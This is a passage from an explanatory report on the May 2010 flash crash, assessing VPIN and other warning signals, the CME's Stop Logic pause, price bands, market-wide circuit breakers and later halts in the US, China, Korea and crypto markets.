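| Earlier days with a reading above the 2:30 level | 26 (4.3%) | 49 (8.1%) |
| Earlier days with at least an hour above the 1:30 level | 39 (6.4%) | 131 (21.7%) |

By these figures, neither version had reached its 99% level when the crash began, let alone stayed above it for an hour. The two teams used different data sources, which could explain small differences but probably not the gap between a record high and a level reached every month. Andersen and Bondarenko offered their VPIN series to other researchers, who can use it to check their claim. Their evidence on the timing is stronger.

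### What VPIN adds to volume and volatility

A high VPIN might still be useful if it gave traders information they could not get more easily elsewhere. Andersen and Bondarenko doubt that it does, because VPIN tends to rise whenever trading speeds up, even if buying and selling are as balanced as before.

They illustrate the problem with an invented bucket of 1,000 contracts. The trades, prices and order stay the same, and only the speed changes:

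| Speed of trading | Minutes of data in the bucket | Measured imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 0 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 0.40 |
| Three times | 2 | 0 |
| Four times | 2 | 0.60 |
| Five times | 2 | 0.80 |
| Six times | 1 | 1.00 |

When the bucket covers six minutes, some minutes count as purchases and others as sales, and they cancel out, but when it fits into one minute, all 1,000 contracts get the same label and the measured imbalance reaches its maximum. If a coin toss decided each minute's label, the imbalance would average about 0.25 for a bucket with ten equally busy minutes and 0.5 for a bucket with two or three.

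On 6 May, every bucket from 2:10 to 4:00 covered three minutes or less of data, and from 2:40 to 2:55 each bucket filled in less than a minute. VPIN therefore had to rise sharply, regardless of who was buying or selling. Andersen and Bondarenko acknowledge that toxic order flow may have caused the heavy trading, but VPIN cannot show this, and anyone could see the heavy trading directly.

They then compared how well several measures forecast the average size of price moves over the next 50 buckets:

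| Measure | Variation in later price moves explained |
|---|---|
| Original VPIN | 8% |
| VPIN calculated as if a coin toss labelled each minute | 27% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 34% |
| Revised VPIN | 39% |
| VIX | 78% |

The original VPIN did worse than a version that ignores prices. The revised VPIN did much better, but large price changes directly increase it and tend to be followed by more large price changes. In *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) tested the measure against the true record of which side of each trade was aggressive. They found that the revised VPIN adds nothing to a forecast that already accounts for recent volatility.

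These forecasts cover all kinds of days, so VPIN could be uninformative in normal markets and still be valuable just before a crash. One crash is too few to rule that out. But the VIX also rose on 6 May, and it rose earlier than VPIN. When Andersen and Bondarenko divided the VIX by its average over the previous 21 days, the result at 2:00 was near the top 1% of its past values, while the revised VPIN was only around its 80th percentile. They chose this comparison after the crash, just as VPIN's inventors chose theirs, so it does not prove that the VIX is a good crash alarm either.

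A version of VPIN that distinguishes net buying from net selling looks more promising. Andersen and Bondarenko found that it barely depended on where the counting started, and that it showed a growing excess of aggressive selling from about 1:00, with a striking increase just after 2:00. They call this pattern a possible warning "in retrospect", but worry that the signed measure mostly follows the price. A trader who watched the price fall all afternoon might have learned little more from it.

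### False alarms

The most favourable figures on how often the revised VPIN gives false alarms come from a 2013 study by Wu and others at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, where López de Prado had an affiliation. Andersen and Bondarenko report that the study searched 16,000 combinations of VPIN settings across many futures contracts. With well-chosen settings, volatility was above average after 93% of the readings over the 99% level, so about 7% were false alarms.

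The 7% error rate is for predicting above-average volatility, which is very common, whereas a flash crash is very rare. Andersen and Bondarenko tried a similar test on the S&P 500 using only the market's recent volatility. When volatility was above its 90% level, 1.2% of the signals were false alarms, and above its 95% level none were. The Berkeley study covered a wider and perhaps more difficult set of markets, so the error rates aren't fully comparable. Still, assuming that a volatile market will stay volatile works very well by this standard.

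A trader who wants to avoid a crash would care more about how often the alarm goes off. The revised VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so even a level that only 1% of readings exceed was passed on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year. Readings passed the 90% level on about 16% of days, or about 40 days a year. Easley and colleagues had once given a temporary trading halt at the 90% level as an example of how regulators might use VPIN.

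A trader who waited for the 99% level would have had no warning before the crash on 6 May, and several false alarms a year. At the 90% level she would have had a warning, but also dozens of others each year that no comparable crash followed. Stopping trading every time would be expensive, and she would probably soon learn to ignore the alarm.

A 2012 study by Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko tested how well VPIN detects one-sided trading in hundreds of Nasdaq shares. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, VPIN detected 91% to 93% of the toxic episodes when it labelled each trade separately, but only 64% to 70% with the revised method. But when Andersen and Bondarenko labelled each E-mini trade separately, high VPIN readings tended to come before calmer markets. The more accurate version is therefore of little use as a crash alarm, at least in the market where the crash began.

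### Price gaps between trading venues

Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY, suggest a different warning sign. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge that shortly before the crash, the same shares began to trade at different prices on different exchanges. The shares whose prices separated first were the first to crash. He compares these price gaps to the weak waves that arrive before an earthquake's destructive ones, and thinks that measuring them might give investors three to ten minutes' notice.

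A lasting gap between a share's prices on different exchanges is more clearly connected to the danger than VPIN is, because it means that sellers on the exchange with the lower price have lost access to buyers elsewhere. A trader can also calculate the gap from public quotes without knowing who is trading.

The breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY would have been a more useful warning for traders in shares than for traders in the E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen place the breakdown only a minute before the trading pause, well after the steep fall had begun. The worst trades in individual shares came later, so a few minutes' warning is more plausible for those shares.

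Late data can also create false gaps. If one exchange's quotes arrive two seconds late in a falling market, its price looks too high even though arbitrage is working. Some public prices were late on 6 May, so a trader who saw the gaps would again have had to work out whether the market or the data had failed. Yueshen doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and he presents the idea as a possibility rather than a tested system.

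### Knowing one's own part

Each firm knew what it had bought and sold, but not how much its trades affected the market. In the four minutes from 2:41, the HFTs aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, an average of 125 each, while the market traded roughly 400,000. A firm that compared its own net sales with that total would have found a share of about 0.03% and reasonably concluded that it was not responsible.

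Total volume is the wrong comparison because so little of it went to buyers who intended to keep their contracts. To see this, the firm would have had to know how many such buyers there were that day, and to know about the Sell Algorithm's volume rule.

Waddell & Reed knew much more about its own part because it knew the size of its order. But it made only a small share of the sales during the steepest minutes of the decline, which might have reassured anyone at the firm who was watching. The program was also running as intended, so there was no error to report.

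A firm that stopped trading had even less evidence. Its records would show no trades after 2:45, and it could not observe what would have happened had it stayed. In the numerical example of ten market makers, the first departure makes the whole market collapse when the flow is 106 but does little harm when it is 95. The departing market maker cannot tell these cases apart, because the difference depends on limits that other firms keep secret.

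### When recognising trouble made it worse

According to the CFTC and SEC staffs' account of the crash, some firms took the large number of NYSE slowdowns as a sign of a system-wide problem, which may have encouraged them to withdraw.

The firms' reading of the slowdowns was sensible and mostly correct. A slowdown in one share might mean that its company had bad news, but slowdowns in hundreds of unrelated shares suggest that something is wrong with the market. But each slowdown followed a sharp price move, so a firm that already knew about the price moves was partly counting the same evidence twice. Leaving the market was prudent whether the firm suspected a failure at the NYSE or a shortage of buyers. If other buyers were disappearing, a market maker who stayed risked becoming the only one left.

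The same problem affects any public warning signal. If many market makers stop trading when VPIN passes 0.5, they will leave at about the same time, and the warning could cause the shortage of liquidity it was meant to predict. Easley and colleagues thought the crash might not have happened if liquidity providers had stayed in the market. They proposed a "VPIN contract", which these firms could trade to monitor and manage their risk. A market maker who owned it could make money as VPIN rose, offsetting some of her trading losses, and so might be able to stay.

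A contract that pays out when markets become dangerous would be better than an alarm alone, but whoever sold it would want a high price. The two sides might also disagree about how much is due, because VPIN depends so much on arbitrary choices, such as where the first bucket starts.

### What a fully informed firm could have done

Suppose one trading firm had known at 2:41 that there was no news, that the data were correct, and that a program would sell more than 40,000 further contracts whatever the price. Suppose it had also known that the price would be back near its earlier level within half an hour.

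The firm would have had to hold about 30,000 contracts to fill the gap between lasting sellers and lasting buyers, at least five times as many as all the HFTs and Market Makers held combined. If it had paid 1,110 on average and the price had still fallen to 1,056, it would have been down $81 million at the low. By the end of the day, at 1,122.5, it would have been up almost $19 million, but only if its lenders and risk managers, who lacked its perfect knowledge, had let it keep the position.

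A more typical firm might have been willing to lose $5 million. To survive a fall of 60 points, it could have bought at most about 1,670 contracts, or one-eighteenth of the gap. The price would probably have fallen nearly as far, and the firm would have used up its capital before the best opportunities arrived.

A firm that knew about the Sell Algorithm could also have made more money by selling ahead of it than by buying. Buying 1,000 contracts at 1,110 and holding them to the close would have earned $625,000. Selling 1,000 at 1,110 and buying them back at 1,070 would have earned $2 million in a few minutes. The firm's sales would have pushed the price down faster at first, although its later purchases would have helped support it near the bottom.

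A small firm could have had more effect at the right moment. A resting order to buy 1,000 contracts just below the market, worth around $53 million, could have absorbed all of the roughly 400 contracts of stop orders behind the last six-point drop before the pause. But the effect might not have lasted long, because once trading resumed, the Sell Algorithm alone sold about 7,000 contracts a minute, enough to use up an order of that size in nine seconds.

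Waddell & Reed was in a different position because it could have reduced the selling pressure by pausing its program. A pause required no extra capital, and the firm did not need to know why the price was falling, only that the fall was abnormal. Pausing might not have prevented the crash, but no other single trader is known to have had such a simple way to help.

### The buyers who did step in

On average, each of the ten largest net buyers between 2:30 and 2:45 bought more than 5,000 contracts, worth about $280 million. That was more than all 16 HFTs combined ever held at one time. These investors bought while the price was collapsing, without seeing the full order book or knowing that the fall was temporary.

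Long-term investors could probably buy during the crash because they needed to know less than a market maker does. A fund that wants to own US shares for years can decide that 1,090 is a good price when the index was at 1,164 the day before. It does not need to know who is selling or whether the price will recover by 3:00. If it buys 5,000 contracts at 1,090 and the price drops to 1,056, it has a temporary loss of $8.5 million, which a large fund can accept. A high-frequency trader would have reached its inventory limit long before it held 5,000 contracts.

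Each buyer had to decide without knowing whether others were about to buy. Ten funds that each bought 5,000 contracts could do far more to steady the price than one fund could. But a fund that expected to be the only buyer had good reason to wait for a lower price, and if several funds waited, the price would fall further. The large buyers have not said publicly what they thought was happening, so it is not known whether any of them recognised a shortage of buyers or simply thought that shares had become cheap.

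## Trading halts and the evidence on whether they work

An exchange-level halt can help buyers who don't know whether others are about to buy. It stops trading until a fixed moment, so buyers who react at different speeds can all have orders in the book when trading restarts. On 6 May 2010 the E-mini had one such halt, lasting five seconds, and the share market as a whole had none.

### The five-second pause

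Kirilenko and colleagues describe Stop Logic, the safeguard the CME used to interrupt chains of stop orders. When pending stop orders would have moved the E-mini's price more than six points, or 24 ticks, the exchange stopped trading. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction like the one at the start of each trading day then set a new price, and normal trading resumed. In other CME contracts the pause could last up to 20 seconds.

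Suppose the last trade was at 1,056, stop orders to sell 400 contracts are pending, and buyers want only 100 contracts within six points below that price. Without a pause, the stop orders would use up those 100 and push the price down further. If buyers use the five-second pause to add orders for 200 contracts at 1,056.00 and 250 at 1,055.75, the auction can fill all 400 sell orders at 1,055.75, so the price drops by one tick instead of more than 24.

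Stop Logic covered only chains of stop orders, which is also why the E-mini could fall by 5–6% before anything stopped it. Most of that fall came in small steps from ordinary aggressive orders.

When one firm pauses its trading, its buy orders disappear while everyone else's selling continues. A halt by the exchange stops the selling too, so a buyer who needs three seconds to check a price can take them without missing anything or being caught by a further fall.

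Five seconds is long enough for a trading program to act, but a risk manager could not have checked her firm's data and positions before 2:45:33. The new buy orders therefore probably came from programs that were still running, or from people who had already decided to buy.

Stop Logic paused trading when a possible price move exceeded a fixed limit, whatever the cause. It would have done the same if Greece had just defaulted. Such a rule is useful when nobody can tell a panic from a shortage of buyers in time, and a false alarm delays trading by only five seconds. But Stop Logic covered only the CME's own products, so SPY and thousands of shares kept trading in New York during the pause.

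### Whether the pause ended the fall

CME Group claimed that the pause let traders provide "much needed liquidity" and ultimately led to the rally. The E-mini's recovery did begin with the pause.

However, the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Stop Logic triggers when the price is falling exceptionally fast, and such falls rarely last, so the price would tend to fall more slowly afterwards even if the safeguard had no effect.

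After the pause, the Sell Algorithm sold faster than before, and the ten largest net sellers sold nearly as much as they had during the fall. The price must have risen because more people were willing to buy. Buyers placed orders during the pause and kept buying after it, as one would expect if the pause helped. But they might have done the same without a pause, because 1,056 was a very low price. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, unrealistically well-informed buyers end the crash without any halt.

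SPY never paused, and it recovered too. SPY normally follows the E-mini, which did turn first. But SPY then rose faster, and for several minutes its buyers paid well over the E-mini price, so they were not just following the E-mini. The E-mini's pause may have reassured some of them, while others probably just thought that shares were cheap.

The pause probably halted the chain of stop orders, which could have pushed the price down several more points within milliseconds. Nobody knows whether, without the pause, the market would have started to recover a few seconds later at a slightly lower price or much later at a far lower one.

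It did not protect individual shares. Accenture traded at one cent more than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed.

### Why no halt stopped the share market

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in a day. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall from the previous day's close. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told senators that the Dow's fall had reached 9.16%, which was not enough to trigger a halt.

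A slightly larger fall would not have triggered a halt either, because the 10% threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m. After that, trading would stop only if the Dow had lost 20%. The rule also measured losses from the previous close, regardless of how fast they happened. A slow 10% slide by lunchtime would have stopped trading for an hour, but the Dow's 5.49% drop in five minutes that afternoon did not trigger a halt.

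The NYSE did have a mechanism that reacted to speed. It switched a share to slower trading when the price reached certain trigger levels, which it called Liquidity Replenishment Points. During a slowdown, the market maker responsible for the share looked for more buyers or sellers. According to Schapiro, the exchange slowed trading even if more orders were already waiting beyond the trigger price. In a long decline, a share could stay in slow mode or keep switching in and out of it.

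A slowdown on one exchange can worsen a price fall when the same share trades on many. Suppose buyers on the NYSE want 5,000 shares at $38, while buyers on another exchange want 300 at $37.50 and then nothing until $30. US rules let other exchanges trade at worse prices than a quote that is not available automatically. If the NYSE slows trading, a seller in a hurry may sell 300 shares at $37.50 and the next 700 at $30, although there are buyers for all of them at $38. The slowdown affects the rest of the market as if a large market maker had stopped trading.

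Euromoney's *FX comment* argued soon after the preliminary report that the slowdowns had probably sped up the fall in this way. It noted that the combined market share of the NYSE and Nasdaq had dropped from 75% to around 50%, so traders had plenty of other places to send orders. Other people told the SEC that the slowdowns had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Trading firms generally said in interviews that the slowdowns had not stopped them from trading, which does not support the view that they sped up the fall. Some orders must have gone elsewhere, but this was probably not the main reason buyers disappeared.

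The exchanges nevertheless accepted that they needed common rules. The heads of six exchanges met Schapiro four days after the crash, and the next day she reported their agreement that any solution had to apply across the whole market (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*).

### From single-share pauses to price bands

The exchanges introduced the first new rule in June 2010. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% or more within five minutes, all US exchanges paused trading in it for another five. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) described the rule as a six-month pilot due to last until 10 December. The exchanges later extended it to more shares and to ETFs.

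This rule had a weakness: it took effect only after somebody had traded at a bad price. It was first used on 16 June, after mistaken trades roughly doubled the price of the Washington Post Company's shares. Trading in the shares was paused even though nothing had happened to the company.

Price bands solve this problem by preventing the bad trade. The exchanges proposed them in April 2011 under the name "limit up–limit down", or LULD. The SEC approved a pilot in May 2012 and made the bands permanent in April 2019. LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the committee of exchanges that runs the system, gives the formula:

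Price band = R ± p × R

Here R is the reference price, usually the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and p is a percentage. For securities priced above $3, p is 5% for heavily traded ETFs and for shares in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, and 10% for most other shares. It is larger for shares at $3 or less. For the index shares and heavily traded ETFs, the bands are twice as wide in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

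If R is $25 and p is 5%, the share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers push the lowest asking price down to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Trading continues if somebody buys the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise, all exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes.

The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 6 May. Accenture had been trading near $40, so its lower limit would have been about $38. Many stop-loss orders would have stayed unfilled until someone bid near that price, instead of executing against a stub quote.

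It is much less clear that the bands would have slowed the fall of the whole market. R is a recent average, so it falls when the price falls. By 2:45:27, SPY was more than 6% below its 2:41 price but, by a rough calculation, only 4% to 5% below its five-minute average. The bands might therefore have affected it only in the last few seconds, or not at all.

The number of limit states and pauses has grown:

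| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 |
| Five-minute pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% |

In 2025 there were about 43 pauses on an average day. The largest companies, with roughly 1,000 stocks, together had fewer than one every two days. Smaller companies' stocks priced at $3 or more made up 41% of all securities but accounted for about 65% of pauses.

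Nearly nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. This suggests that most shortages of buyers or sellers at the edge of a band are very brief, though it doesn't show how prices would have moved without the band. The committee saw no need to change the bands.

### The rules for the whole market

Since 2013, the market-wide breakers have used the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous close now stops trading in shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies.

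These rules would probably have stopped trading on 6 May. A 7% fall from the E-mini's previous close of 1,164 would take it to about 1,082, and the contract passed that level at around 2:45. The rule follows the index, which may have fallen 7% slightly later, so the halt would have begun at about the same time as Stop Logic's pause. Most of the steep fall would already have happened, but the 15-minute halt would have covered the period when most of the trades at absurd prices in individual shares took place.

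CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that trading in E-mini futures now halts if, and only if, a market-wide breaker stops trading in shares. The E-mini also has price limits at the same three percentages as the breakers. If it falls to the 7% limit before the index does, traders can still trade at or above that price, but not below it. After a 7% or 13% halt, futures reopen after ten minutes, five minutes before shares do, so share traders can see a futures price before they resume trading.

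The CME also still uses very short pauses. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a mechanism that stops trades for a few seconds while traders enter, change or cancel orders. It can also stop trading in the related options, and the exchange then cancels market makers' bulk quotes in those options. A pause that helps refill the futures order book can therefore briefly empty the options book. Databento, a data company, reports several of these pauses in share index futures on 9 April 2025, after the important news that the US government had suspended new tariffs. The S&P 500 rose by more than 9% that day. A mechanism that measures only price moves will interrupt trading even when the new price is right.

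Trading at night needs its own rules because there are fewer buyers and sellers. Between 6:00 p.m. and 9:30 a.m., the E-mini cannot move more than 7% from its afternoon price, and a move of more than 3.5% within an hour triggers a two-minute pause. US exchanges are also preparing to trade shares overnight. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., which the exchanges expect to start using on 6 December 2026.

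Most overnight bands will run from 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last trade by 7:45 p.m., to 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and then falls to $46 by that time, its limits will be $36.80 and $60. Trading will not pause automatically when a share reaches a limit. The share's main exchange can stop trading, but then the share will not reopen until the overnight session is over. This makes sense if buyers are unlikely to appear at two in the morning, although it leaves owners unable to sell for hours.

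### How halts have performed

The new US rules had their first serious test on 24 August 2015. Worries about China's economy caused heavy selling at the opening, and within about five minutes SPY was 7.8% below its previous close. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, because the S&P 500 was down only a little over 5%. Many NYSE shares had not yet opened, so the index still used their old prices.

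The price bands, however, caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, as many as in 30 average days of 2025. One large ETF that tracked the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, far more than the index had fallen. As on 6 May, market makers struggled to value ETFs, this time because paused or unopened shares had no current prices. Some funds also reopened at prices that were much too low, rose quickly to the new upper limit and paused again.

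Pauses that protect a single share can interfere with arbitrage when hundreds of shares pause at different times. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen, so that trading everywhere waits for an auction on the main exchange. But nobody traded at one cent that morning, partly because of the bands.

China had a worse experience with trading halts in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5%, and the fall reached 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index passed both thresholds so quickly that the whole session, including the halt, lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

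In March 2020, when investors realised how serious the coronavirus pandemic was, the US market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days:

| Date | Start of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so prices did not recover after the halt. But the news was terrible, and shares probably should have been cheaper. A fairer test is whether people could trade in an orderly way afterwards, and on the whole they could. The 13% threshold did not trigger a halt on any of these days. A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though the exchanges were judging their own rules. In Brazil, the circuit breaker halted trading six times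 in ten days that month, according to Exame's *Circuit breaker* (2026).

South Korea has had many trading halts recently. Its circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes if the Kospi, the country's main share index, stays at least 8% below its previous close for one minute. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) reported that the halt on 7 July was the sixth of the year and only the twelfth in the exchange's history. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that there had been eight that year by 29 July. Investors were selling semiconductor shares that day because they doubted that technology companies' heavy spending on AI would pay off.

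The halts evidently did not prevent further bad days, but a 20-minute halt is unlikely to change investors' views of semiconductor companies. Price movements later the same day are more informative. On 7 July the Kospi's lowest point was 8.19% below the previous close, so it barely fell any further after the halt. *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) reported another halt on 15 October. The index closed that day down 7.57%, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%*, so it barely recovered. When prices stay close to their level at the halt, the fall looks more like a response to news than the result of a temporary lack of buyers.

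The Korean halt also differs from Stop Logic in that traders can cancel orders during the 20 minutes but cannot enter new ones, according to UA.News. The order book can therefore only shrink until a ten-minute auction lets buyers return. Meanwhile, American ETFs that own Korean shares may keep trading, and their prices can drift away from the value of those shares.

The cryptocurrency market, which trades day and night on many exchanges, shows what can happen when no rule halts them all together. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with new 100% tariffs, and bitcoin fell by about 14%. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price drops by 10%, so the exchange automatically sells her position before that happens. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures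 within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar on some others. A halt across all exchanges might have given arbitrageurs time to move money to Binance. But crypto traders can borrow far more than most share investors, and this alone could explain much of the damage. If Binance had halted trading on its own, its customers might simply have sold other assets elsewhere, just as sellers could bypass the NYSE in 2010.

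### The rush to sell before a halt

A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to interrupt. Suppose trading stops when the market falls 7%, and it is already down 6%. An investor who needs cash today would normally wait for a better price. But if trading may stop in a few minutes, she has a good reason to sell now. If many investors do the same, their selling pushes the fall to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

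In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) used a theoretical model to show that traders bring their trades forward when they expect a halt, which can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely. He also considered two linked markets, only one of which has a circuit breaker. As the price approaches the level that triggers a halt, trading moves to the other market, which then becomes more volatile. This strengthens the case for halting linked markets together rather than separately.

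Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain the effect through borrowing. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. This is safe for an optimist as long as she can sell at any moment. During a halt she cannot, and a large fall at the reopening could leave her unable to repay. Before the halt begins, she therefore has to sell the shares she bought with borrowed money. The pessimists must buy them, and they pay only what they think the shares are worth. As the price approaches the threshold, it becomes more volatile and trading increases.

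China's two bad days fit this theory well. After the first halt, the index had to fall only two more points to close the market for the rest of the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. In the United States, the 7% and 13% thresholds are six points apart, and reaching 13% halts trading for only another 15 minutes. The Chinese rule was therefore close to the worst case, and its failure is weaker evidence against a better-designed breaker.

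The magnet effect is hard to measure in actual crashes because a market that has just fallen by 6% is often still falling, with or without a breaker at 7%. Separating the effect from a fall that would have continued anyway would require a comparison with similar falls in a market that has no threshold, and no two crashes are that similar. The Korean halts are weak evidence against a strong effect at higher thresholds, since the index fell no further than 8.19% on 7 July, but the next threshold was far away at 15%.

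The objection hardly applies to Stop Logic, because nobody needs to sell early to avoid being locked in for five seconds. Traders also couldn't see each other's stop orders, so hardly anyone could have known that the pause was about to start. But five seconds is too short for a bank to lend more money or for a risk manager to approve a restart. Longer halts allow more time for such decisions, but they also give traders more reason to sell beforehand.

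### Rules for individual traders

A halt comes late, since prices must already have moved a long way. Rules for individual orders or firms could act sooner.

The most direct remedy for a large seller is a price limit, which Waddell & Reed's program lacked. Like a market maker's pause, a price limit makes a firm stop trading, but it removes sales from the market rather than purchases. A minimum duration for the sale, or a limit on the gap between the E-mini and SPY, carries less risk than a price limit of leaving a hedge incomplete.

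Exchanges can also limit the prices at which orders execute. In 2010, CME Group already applied "protection points" to market orders and stop orders. If a stop order to sell triggered at 1,060 with three points of protection, it could execute only at 1,057 or above. This helps explain why E-minis never traded at absurd prices, while stop-loss orders in shares could sell at one cent. The drawback is that a protected order may remain unfilled in a panic.

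Brokers can check orders before they reach the exchange. In her May testimony to the Senate, Schapiro described a proposal to end "unfiltered" access, which let some customers send orders straight to an exchange under their broker's identity without effective checks by the broker. The rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check, among other things, that an order is within the customer's credit limit and is not an obvious error.

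This rule addresses accidents like the one at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The rule was already in force, but Knight's checks were inadequate. The Sell Algorithm, in contrast, would have passed checks for credit and obvious errors, because it sent small orders, worked as intended and belonged to a manager with a $75 billion portfolio. A useful check would have had to compare the speed of the whole sale with the resting buy orders, which only the exchange could see in full.

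To keep buyers in the market, the SEC approved rules in late 2010 that effectively banned stub quotes. For the largest shares, market makers had to quote within 8% of the best price during most of the day. If a share trades at $40, a market maker must bid at least $36.80. But an order for 100 shares is usually enough to satisfy the rule. Ten such orders would cover only 1,000 shares, too few to absorb a wave of stop-loss orders.

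European rules have required more since 2018. Firms that use algorithms to make markets must agree to quote for at least half of the trading day. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including volatility extreme enough to trigger safeguards in most of the securities on an exchange. Some firms might fail in a crash or refuse to make markets at all without that exception, but it means the duty can lapse on an afternoon like 6 May, when sellers need it most.
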